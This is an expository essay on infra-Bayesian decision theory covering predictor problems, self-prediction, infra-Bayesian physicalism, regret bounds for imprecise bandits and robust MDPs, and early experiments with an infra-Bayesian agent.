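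An agent that leaves the prediction open also needs a suitable decision rule. If the agent in XOR blackmail weighted the two predictions equally and averaged their losses, it would pay, because paying would have a loss of about 0.0055 and refusing 0.01. A best-case rule would work if contradictions counted as infinitely bad instead of harmless, since the prediction in the best case would then be correct. But it would fail on a different transparent problem, where Omega's decision depends on what the agent would do if it saw that box B was empty. The best case for an agent that always takes both boxes would be that Omega had wrongly predicted it would take only B and had therefore filled B. Nothing the agent did on seeing a full box would contradict that prediction.

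Kosoy's main reply is that causal and evidential decision theory are the wrong standard of comparison, because they assume the agent already knows how its world works. Kosoy would rather compare agents that learn by playing the same game repeatedly. An ordinary reinforcement learner learns to one-box in Newcomb's original problem, where taking one box is reliably followed by a million dollars. But it doesn't reach the best possible reward in every such repeated game. In counterfactual mugging, it learns that paying always loses $100, and it has no hypothesis that can connect the prizes after tails with what it would have done after heads. An infra-Bayesian agent provably approaches the best reward in any such game that is pseudocausal, if its prior includes the right model.

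This is an advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning, but a Bayesian with a prior over policy-dependent hypotheses isn't an ordinary reinforcement learner. Even an agent with no model of Omega could learn to do well in a repeated game by treating each policy as a single option, trying them all and favouring those that earned the most. Kosoy accepts that this would work but considers it blind trial and error. A model that shares the structure of the problem should let an agent learn from far fewer rounds. When Kosoy made this argument, nobody had proposed an algorithm guaranteed to learn quickly with models like Gelb's, although Kosoy thought one very likely existed.

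Kosoy also argues that being predicted is a reason to use partial models, because an agent can't fully predict someone who is predicting it. Kosoy considers reflective oracles a fragile alternative, since the agents must share one. In the problems above, however, a Bayesian who chooses policies doesn't have to simulate Omega, only to know how Omega responds to each policy. Gelb's model requires the same information. The argument for leaving Omega's behavior unspecified is stronger when the agent doesn't know how Omega will respond, as in Ingrid's betting game.

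## How should an agent reason about its own action as an event in the world?

The agents that did well against predictors started from a rule that takes a policy as input and returns the policy's consequences. An agent that models itself as part of the world has no such input, because its choice is one of the facts the model describes. If the possible worlds in its model are complete, each one specifies what the agent does. A probability distribution over those worlds therefore assigns a probability to the agent's choice before the agent makes it.

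### Five dollars or ten

That probability caused the division by zero in the earlier choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. An agent that relies on proofs instead of probabilities can do even worse. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant imagine such an agent, which knows its own code and the code of its world. The world pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent searches at length for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise it takes the $10.

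With enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5, even though the real payoffs are $5 and $10 and one would expect it to find no such proof. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If the agent takes the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true, and so is every other statement of the form "if I take the $10, then B".

Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

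1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent will find it and take the $5.
2. The world then pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can prove this much about itself.

Löb's theorem completes the argument. If one can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", one can prove P. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5. More thought won't help, because every step is valid and P is true.

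The example depends partly on making the $10 the default. A different agent might search for any proof about what the two bills pay, starting with the shortest, and take the better bill according to the proof it finds. This agent takes the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But if someone rewrites the world's code to do the same thing in a way that is harder to analyse, the genuine proof gets longer and the spurious one doesn't, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

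An agent can avoid dividing by zero if it is slightly uncertain about what it will do, but the resulting estimates may be unreasonable. No agent can be sure that its hardware will work, so some uncertainty is justified. The Bayesian agents that use reflective oracles take a similar approach by giving every action some positive probability. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Going right is then strong evidence of damage, which would have many other bad consequences. If the agent goes left for that reason, it has made a mistake, and it may never go right often enough to discover the error.

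### Should a deliberating agent predict itself?

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that someone choosing among options should have no credences about which one she will take. In Levi's phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction. Her model can still cover the weather, other people and the consequences of each option, but it is partial because it assigns no probabilities to her own choice.

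One of Spohn and Levi's arguments against assigning probabilities to your own choices is about betting. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives the example of choosing between red and white wine at dinner. Suppose white is worth $1 more to you than red, and someone offers you a ticket that pays $10 if you choose red. The ticket is worth up to $9 to you, because you can buy it and then order red. If it pays only 50 cents, you will order white anyway, so it is worth nothing to you. Your betting rate on red is 90% with the first ticket and 0% with the second, so neither rate seems to measure how likely you think you are to choose red. Spohn and Levi also argue that such probabilities would be useless, since you choose by comparing the values of the options.

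Levi defended the view against Wlodek Rabinowicz in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Rabinowicz had distinguished a strong thesis, that a deliberating agent gives her options no probabilities, from a weak one, that she never gives them a probability of 0 or 1. Levi thinks the weak thesis is false as Rabinowicz words it. The weak thesis would prevent the division by zero, but it wouldn't help the agent that fears cosmic rays, because that agent's probability of going right is already above zero.

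Joyce replied to Levi in 2002 that causal decision theory doesn't require agents to predict their own acts, and that Levi relies on a flawed way of measuring belief. If a bet changes what you want to do, its price is a poor measure of what you expected beforehand, but you may still have had an expectation. Joyce also holds that beliefs about one's own acts are essential to agency and freedom, although they don't help justify the choice.

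Alan Hájek's objection in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) concerns the rest of probability theory. The usual definition of conditional probability is

P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a)

If a is one of the agent's options and P(a) doesn't exist, the formula for conditional probability given a has no value. Bayesian updating on a and the usual definition of independence also require P(a), so they are undefined too. On Levi's view, this would happen every time anyone deliberated. An evidential decision theorist who agreed with Levi would have to treat the probability of an outcome given an act as basic, because she could no longer calculate it from the formula.

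Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about what words such as "credence" and "prediction" mean. They connect Levi's thesis to the way people normally answer questions about their own minds. If you ask yourself whether you intend to order red, you think about the wine, not about evidence of your habits. Vavova describes the thesis as a claim about what it is rational to take into account while deliberating. On that reading, you could be 70% confident that you will order red and still set this aside when you choose, and Joyce could accept that. This reading is enough to handle the choice between the two bills, since the agent goes wrong only when it uses a prediction of its own choice to calculate what the $10 would bring.

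### Hypotheses that leave the policy open

An infra-Bayesian law gives a set of distributions for each policy but, as Levi recommends, no probability that the agent will follow one policy rather than another. This makes it a first-person hypothesis, one that takes the agent's choice of policy as an input. A third-person hypothesis describes the history of the whole world, including the agent's behaviour, so to consider a policy the agent has to update on the event that it follows that policy.

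One can translate between laws, which are first-person hypotheses, and third-person hypotheses. Combining complete uncertainty about the policy with the consequences that the law gives for each policy turns a law into a third-person hypothesis. Updating a third-person hypothesis on each policy in turn produces a law. Translating a third-person hypothesis into first-person form and back recovers the original only if it contains no predictions about the agent.

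The contents of the third-person description also limit how the agent's choice can matter. If the description includes the agent's policy, other parts of the world can respond to that policy. If it includes only the history of actions and observations, a choice can matter only by contradicting some histories, as in the pseudocausal problems. If it includes only how the environment responds to each action, the choice has ordinary causal effects.

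The update that translates between them treats a contradiction as the best possible outcome, like the model of Newcomb-like problems in which acting against a prediction counts as no loss. On a scale from 0 to 1, the value of an action a is

V(a) = lowest value, over all P in the set, of [sum of P(h) × U(h) over histories h in which the agent does a] + P(the agent doesn't do a)

The cosmic-ray example shows how much depends on the set. Suppose going left is worth 0.4 and going right 0.5, but either is worth 0 if a ray strikes.

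| Distributions in the hypothesis | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: left with probability 0.999, otherwise a ray sends the agent right | 0.4006 | 0.999 | right |
| Two: certainly left, or certainly right with a ray | 0.4 | 0 | left |
| Two: the agent intends left or intends right, and a ray reverses it with probability 0.001 | 0.4006 | 0.5005 | right |

In the first row, the agent goes right for a bad reason. It values going right at almost 1 only because it is almost sure that it won't go right. By the same reasoning, an agent confident that it would never launch nuclear weapons would want to launch them. In the second hypothesis, going right brings the ray, so going left is correct. The third hypothesis describes an agent that is free to choose and has a small chance of malfunctioning. This hypothesis gives the sensible answer because, for each direction,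 the set contains a distribution under which the agent almost certainly goes that way.

The choice between the $5 and $10 bills works in the same way. Let $20 be worth 1. Suppose the hypothesis contains one distribution in which the agent takes the $5 and gets $5, and another in which it takes the $10 and gets $10. Taking the $5 is then worth 0.25 and taking the $10 is worth 0.5, so the agent takes the $10. But if the second distribution pairs taking the $10 with getting nothing, taking the $10 is worth 0 and the agent takes the $5.

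Leaving the choice open therefore solves only part of the problem. The agent no longer divides by zero, and it has no prediction of its own act that could make a false "if" statement count as true. But it still needs a hypothesis with the right consequences for the act it doesn't take, and the formula doesn't supply one. Nor does this benefit require sets of distributions over anything except the policy, since a Bayesian with one complete hypothesis for each policy also leaves the policy open.

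Another argument for treating one's own choice as open is that an agent's decision procedure can read the agent's forecasts and then do more computing before it acts. For forecasting purposes, the agent's choice therefore resembles the move of an opponent with more computing power, like the bit-setter who reads the agent's probability before setting bit 13.

### Which programs does the world run?

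A law still assumes a fixed boundary, across which the agent sends actions and receives observations. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) try to remove this boundary. Physics describes particles and fields, not the pixels of an agent's camera. To use physics as a hypothesis, an ordinary agent has to add "bridge rules", which locate the agent in the physical world and translate between that world and the agent's observations.

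Bridge rules make hypotheses longer, and thinking in terms of observations distorts which hypotheses count as simple. Suppose someone throws a towel over an agent's camera. The hypothesis "when every pixel is black, a constant of physics changes" is a short addition to a theory about pixels, so an agent whose prior favours short hypotheses has to take it seriously. The same claim is very long in the language of physics because it has to describe the camera.

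A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical world and the outputs of programs. The agent is uncertain about the outputs because it can't run every program. The two parts are connected, since if a computer runs a program and displays the result, for example, the number on the screen depends on the program's output. One of the programs is the agent's own code, which takes a history of actions and observations as input and outputs the next action.

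The bridge transform takes such a hypothesis and works out which programs the physical world runs. Roughly, the world runs a program if the world would have looked different had the program's output been different. Suppose the agent leaves open whether a program outputs 0 or 1. It believes that a certain light will be on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1, and with probability 0.2 if the output is 0. Kosoy and Appel prove that, in a case like this,

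lower probability that the world runs the program = ½ × sum of |P₁(x) − P₀(x)| over all physical outcomes x

where P₁ and P₀ are the distributions over physical outcomes for the two outputs. Here the result is ½ × (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7. If the two distributions were identical, it would be 0.

The general definition attaches a set to each possible combination of outputs and physical history. The set contains the actual outputs and any others that the physical world doesn't distinguish from them. Replacing the actual outputs with any others in the set must give a combination that the original hypothesis still allows. If a program has the same output in every member of the set, the world runs that program.

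This definition needs hypotheses that leave a program's outputs open. Suppose a Bayesian gives a program's two possible outputs, 0 and 1, a probability of 1/2 each, and nothing physical depends on the program. Replacing every 0 with a 1 would raise the probability of output 1 from 1/2 to 1, which the Bayesian's hypothesis doesn't allow, so the transform can't treat the outputs as interchangeable. Kosoy has explained that with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, the transform counts more or less every program as running. A set of distributions can leave the outputs open, which choosing whole policies would not do.

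It also makes the result depend on what the agent knows. Applying the transform to a hypothesis that includes 7 × 9 = 63 implies that the world contains this fact, even if nobody has ever done the calculation. Kosoy and Appel ask whether there is then any objective answer to which programs are running. They suggest there may be, because an agent is part of the physical world, and any fact it learns is then present in the agent.

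An agent can use the transform to locate itself in the world. On AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of an agent that wonders whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent compares the case where its code responds to a red room by raising the left hand with the case where it responds by raising the right. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The number of copies of the agent makes no difference. Kosoy argues that nobody could count them anyway, since it is unclear whether a computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors is running one copy or two.

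To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the possibilities in which its code's outputs match that policy, and finds the highest expected loss among them. It chooses the policy for which this loss is lowest. The outputs must match only on histories that the world has run from the beginning. Otherwise the agent would be responsible for simulated copies with false memories, and it could never trust its own memory enough to learn. Kosoy and Appel call this definition tentative, but they proved that it gives the same expected losses as an ordinary causal law when there is a real boundary between agent and environment.

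In the example of the two bills, the hypothesis would leave open what the agent's code outputs and connect each possible output to the payment that follows. The agent considers the output "take the $10" without first giving it a probability. As before, it does well only if its hypothesis connects that output to $10.

### Why must more always be better?

A physicalist agent's loss function depends on which programs the world runs and what they output, but not directly on physical objects. An agent that wants diamonds must therefore start with a theory of physics in which "diamond" is defined. It then wants the world to run the computations in which that theory produces diamonds. Kosoy accepts that such an agent does not distinguish between a thing and a simulation of it.

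The loss function must also be monotonic, which means that the loss can never increase because the world runs more programs. Suppose an agent cares only about its own experiences of a red room and a green room. Write L(R) for its loss if it experiences only the red one, L(G) for only the green one, L(RG) for both and L(none) for neither. Then

L(none) ≥ L(R) ≥ L(RG) and L(none) ≥ L(G) ≥ L(RG)

The agent may prefer either room to the other, but it can't prefer to experience neither. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself never makes things worse, however unhappy that copy is. In the loss function that Kosoy and Appel construct for selfish agents, the best-off copy determines the loss. For an agent that cares about the whole world, nothing is worse than the destruction of everything.

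The requirement arises because the bridge transform can establish that the world runs a program, but never that it doesn't. A more detailed description of the same world might always reveal more programs. In Kosoy's example, something beneath quantum fields could encode a great many suffering people. An agent that wants a program not to run assumes the worst case, in which the program runs no matter what the agent does. If the agent's loss were 0 for never seeing a red room and 1 for seeing one, it would act as if both outcomes had a loss of 1 and make no effort to avoid the room.

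People seem to have preferences that the rule forbids, since they can imagine lives and worlds worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel offer four responses, in rough order of plausibility. The first is that humans aren't perfect physicalists, and evolution gave them no reason to be. The second is that something in the formalism is wrong. The third is that an agent can never be certain that death is the end. If it gives some probability to an afterlife, it may rank death above the worst outcomes without violating the rule. The fourth is to accept the strange consequences. A year later, Kosoy still considered the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

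Kosoy and Appel also argue that the practical harm might be small. An AI that adopted a monotonic version of a person's preferences would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and a future worse than destruction, but it would face that choice only if something had already gone badly wrong. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some good and some terrible, because the terrible ones would not make the outcome worse by its preferences. They think it would usually have no reason to do this, except when it serves several people and builds a separate world for each. Alice's world might then contain things that Bob would regard as atrocities.

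*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the requirement with a "conservative" bridge transform, whose mathematics Kosoy devised. The original transform allows for any number of hidden programs, while the new one starts from the possibilities in which the world runs as few programs as the hypothesis permits. An agent can then be sure that a program isn't running, and can prefer that it doesn't run.

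The drawback is that the agent may have to take back its conclusions. Suppose a program outputs 1 or 2, the physical world has only one possible state, and the agent knows nothing about the output. Under the conservative transform, the agent concludes that the world doesn't run the program. If it then learns that the output is 1, it concludes that the world does run the program, a possibility it had excluded. Under the original transform, the agent allows for both possibilities from the start. Kleene's persistent tables never require such a reversal. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning. Nobody had tested that expectation by 2025, when *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* listed the lack of a learning theory for physicalist agents, including regret bounds, as the biggest remaining gap.

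## What do partial models gain and cost an agent that learns by acting?

Physicalist agents still lack regret bounds, but researchers have proved such bounds for infra-Bayesian agents in simpler settings. Regret is the reward that an agent misses because it has to learn about its environment while acting in it. Suppose an agent plays one of two slot machines in each of 1,000 rounds. Machine A pays $1 with probability 0.7 and machine B with probability 0.3. Someone who knew this would always play A and earn $700 on average, so an agent that earns $650 on average has a regret of $50. In general,

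regret = N × (expected reward per round from the best option) − (agent's expected total reward)

where N is the number of rounds. If regret grows in proportion to N, the agent goes on losing the same amount per round forever. If it grows more slowly, the average loss per round approaches zero. When each machine's probability is fixed, good algorithms have a regret that grows like √N, so a hundred times as many rounds bring only ten times the regret. No algorithm can guarantee a slower rate for every set of machines.

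### Measuring regret against the worst case

Suppose instead that machine A's probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and machine B's between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every round, perhaps in response to the agent's earlier choices, so past payouts are a poor guide to which machine is better now. The agent can still guarantee an average of 40 cents a round by always playing B.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) measures regret against this guaranteed amount, as infra-Bayesian learning guarantees do. Each option has a credal set of outcome distributions. Regret over N rounds is N times the highest guaranteed amount among the options, minus the agent's expected total reward in the least favourable environment.

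This standard is weaker than the usual one. If A in fact always pays with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.4, an agent that always plays B earns on average 30 cents a round less than it would by playing A, yet its regret by Kosoy's definition is zero. The definition also lets an agent waste rounds. Suppose there is a third machine that never pays, and B happens to pay 80% of the time. An agent could play the third machine whenever its winnings were comfortably above 40 cents a round, and its regret would still be close to zero.

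A stricter standard would compare the agent with the best single policy in hindsight, but no agent can learn quickly enough to meet it in general. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves this with an example based on a combination lock. In each episode, the agent chooses between two actions at each of a fixed number of steps, and it gets a high reward only if its choices match a hidden code from start to finish. An opponent scrambles the intermediate states at random, so the agent can't tell when it has the first half right. With 20 steps there are about a million possible codes, and the agent needs on the order of a million episodes before its average loss starts to fall. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) shows that the difficulty remains in general even if the agent sees everything the opponent does and the opponent chooses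 from only a few policies.

### Learning a model that leaves something open

Kosoy's main example is a city's traffic lights. Every day an algorithm sets how long each light stays red or green, then measures the traffic. In a simplified version, residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of trips is an unknown constant, but the split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights. Each hypothesis specifies the expected total but not the split. A separate road has its own average number of trips, which is also constant and unknown.

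The algorithm for learning such hypotheses keeps a list of those that fit the data so far. It pessimistically scores each one by the reward it guarantees, then optimistically picks the one with the highest score. It repeats the best option under that hypothesis until the average outcome lets it narrow the list substantially. The agent gets at least the guaranteed reward if the hypothesis is right, so a lower reward is evidence against the hypothesis.

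Kosoy proves that, apart from logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with N, this algorithm's regret is at most proportional to

(R / S) × Z² × W^(5/6) × √N

Z is the dimension of the hypothesis space, roughly the number of unknown quantities. W is the number of equations that a hypothesis imposes on the average outcome, two in the traffic example. R resembles a condition number, a measure of how much small errors in data can distort an estimate. S is the sine of an angle. It is small if the outcomes that satisfy the equations barely touch the range of possible outcomes, in which case a slight change in the equations can greatly change what may happen. The bound doesn't depend on the number of options, so it covers the infinitely many ways of timing the lights.

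The rate in N is therefore the same as for ordinary slot machines, even though part of the environment never becomes predictable. Regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of N if there is a gap between hypotheses, meaning that any hypothesis that could lead the agent to choose a worse option makes predictions about that option that are wrong by at least some minimum amount.

These results depend on hypotheses that are equations. Hypotheses that only set limits, such as "at least 500 trips a day", can be much harder to learn, because data that satisfy a limit by a wide margin give little information about where it lies. Kosoy gives a family of examples with a continuous range of options in which each hypothesis is nearly a single inequality. In D dimensions, regret can then grow like N^((D − 3)/(D − 1)). For D = 21 the exponent is 0.9, close to the linear growth expected without learning.

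### Several true models at once

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to a much wider class of problems. A single round can now be an episode of many steps, for which the agent chooses a policy. As before, each model gives a convex set of distributions for every choice, and the environment may pick from that set in any way, including in response to the agent's history.

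An agent with low regret under every model in its class will earn, on average, at least about as much as the highest amount that any true model guarantees. Suppose the agent with two machines has a second model, which specifies only that A pays at least 60% of the time. If both models are true, the agent eventually averages at least about 60 cents a round. If only the original model is true, it still averages at least about 40. A richer class of models can also prevent the waste described above, because if it includes a true model in which B pays at least 75% of the time, the agent must eventually average at least about 75 cents to have low regret under that model.

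The agent makes its forecasts with a betting market, much like Kosoy's earlier forecaster for incomplete models. To choose actions, it also needs a pessimist, a bettor that profits whenever the forecasts overestimate the reward. Suppose that, according to a true model, an option's reward is at least 0.7. The actual reward is 0.8, but the market keeps forecasting 0.9. That forecast is consistent with the model, so the model's bettor has no reason to bet against it. Without the pessimist's bets to correct the forecast, the agent would keep overrating the option.

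To choose an action, the agent weighs the reward it might lose now against what it could learn. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how much reward it may have to give up under models it can't yet tell apart from its forecast. How fast this coefficient shrinks as the permitted error shrinks largely determines whether regret over T rounds can grow like a power of T with an exponent below 1, although Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds on regret don't match exactly.

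### Robust Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning already had a theory of partial models. Its standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. In a robust Markov decision process, they determine only a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst one.

Most of this research assumes that the set is a ball, containing every distribution within some distance of a central one, and that the agent trains in a simulator that follows the central distributions. The agent then has to perform well in a real environment that differs somewhat from the simulator. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) shows that if the balls are small enough, the agent needs data of the same order as in ordinary reinforcement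 learning. If they are very large, the problem turns into planning for the worst possible path, because the balls then include distributions that make even the rarest transition certain. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) proves a √K regret bound over K episodes under some further conditions, where regret is the sum of the differences between the best achievable worst-case value and the worst-case value of the policy used in each episode.

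Appel and Kosoy object that this approach moves the assumption of realizability to the simulator, which must be accurate and must itself be among the things the agent can learn exactly. Their agent learns from the real environment, and its sets needn't be balls. With H steps per episode, S states and A actions, they prove that regret over T episodes grows no faster, apart from logarithmic factors, than

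H × √(S³ × A × T)

The earlier bound for this problem, by Tian and colleagues, grows like T^(2/3). If one scales the rewards the same way and ignores constants and logarithms, the new bound falls below it only after about S⁷ × A episodes, which is 40 million for ten states and four actions. Tian and colleagues' algorithm is also computationally efficient, unlike Appel and Kosoy's. It is an open question whether any efficient algorithm can achieve the √T rate.

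### The first working agent

Aryal and colleagues built the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner in 2026. To make the calculations manageable, it stores only the corners of its infradistribution, since the other members never change the lowest value. The infra-Bayesian update moves these corners without creating new ones. At each step, the agent compares a finite list of policies, including random ones, and follows the one with the highest lower expectation.

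As a check, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent an ordinary prior with no ambiguity and compared it with a Bayesian agent on four pairs of slot machines. The two behaved identically.

In the next experiment, machine A paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and machine B with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays B, which costs it at most 30 cents a round compared with playing A. An agent that always plays A can lose 50 cents a round compared with playing B, if A pays with probability 0.3 and B with 0.8. The comparison favours the infra-Bayesian agent because each Bayesian agent started certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some chose A. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed combinations would also have chosen B. The experiment therefore shows that a Bayesian agent's choice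 depends on its prior, but not that an agent with a sensible prior does worse than the infra-Bayesian one.

The infra-Bayesian agent also learns nothing here. It would keep playing B even if A had paid more for a thousand rounds, because its only hypothesis allows A's payouts to drop at any moment. An agent that also had the model under which A pays at least 60% of the time could have tested that model.

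### Traps and bad priors

In the most informative experiment, an agent chooses between two arms, one of which may be a trap. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world, pulling the better-paying arm occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm pays more, but none to whether the world is safe or risky. Regret here is relative to the best policy for the actual world.

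| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 steps and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. The trapped arm then has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.3 per pull, 9.6 less than the other arm. At the median, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the trapped arm once, and the Bayesian agent with the bad prior pulled it about 63 times. Only a catastrophe can reveal the trap, so the Bayesian agent tends to keep pulling until one happens. Thompson sampling, which chooses hypotheses at random, hardly helped, with a median regret of 595.2.

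A Bayesian needs only a rough prior to avoid this. If it knows which arm gives a reward more often and assigns probability q to a risky world, it values that arm at 0.7 − 10q and the other at 0.3, so it avoids the first arm whenever q is above 4%. A prior of 10% would have made it cautious, even though that is far below the true share of 99%. The Bayesian's hypotheses always included the true world, and it did badly because of the weights it gave them, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when realizability fails.

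In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm about 99% of the time. It avoids the better arm because of the possible trap, so it gathers almost no evidence that the arm is safe. Going by the medians, it does 600 better in a risky world and 39.2 worse in a safe one than the Bayesian that expects 1% risky worlds. Its caution is therefore worthwhile if more than about 6% of worlds are risky. But someone who could estimate that share could also have given the Bayesian a better prior. If Aryal and colleagues had put weights on the safe and risky families instead, their agent would have been an ordinary Bayesian, because neither family leaves anything else unspecified.

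### A predictor with known accuracy

The agent also played a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the predictor is right with probability a, one-boxing pays 10a dollars on average. Two-boxing pays $1 after a right prediction and $11 after a wrong one, which averages 11 − 10a dollars. The two averages are equal when a is 0.55. The agent took two boxes below that accuracy and one box above it, which is the best policy in each case.

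Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and its beliefs never changed. Given the same information, an evidential decision theorist would make the same choices, and so would a Bayesian who chooses whole policies. Aryal and colleagues report that the approach also finds the best policy in several related games, some of which require the agent to randomise.

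### From bounds to working agents

Aryal and colleagues describe their agent's regret as linear, while the theoretical bounds grow like √N. The two results are compatible because they measure regret against different standards. An agent that always plays B can lose 30 cents a round forever compared with the best machine in the actual world, and still lose nothing compared with the guarantee of 40 cents.

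The experiments also don't test most of what the theory is meant to do. They cover problems with a few possible outcomes and no states that carry over between steps, and the researchers chose the sets of hypotheses by hand. No experiment gives the agent a prior over several partial laws and lets it learn which ones hold, which is how an infra-Bayesian agent is supposed to escape excessive caution. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm does learn which models hold in problems with many steps, but it would take too much computation to run on any but the smallest of these problems.
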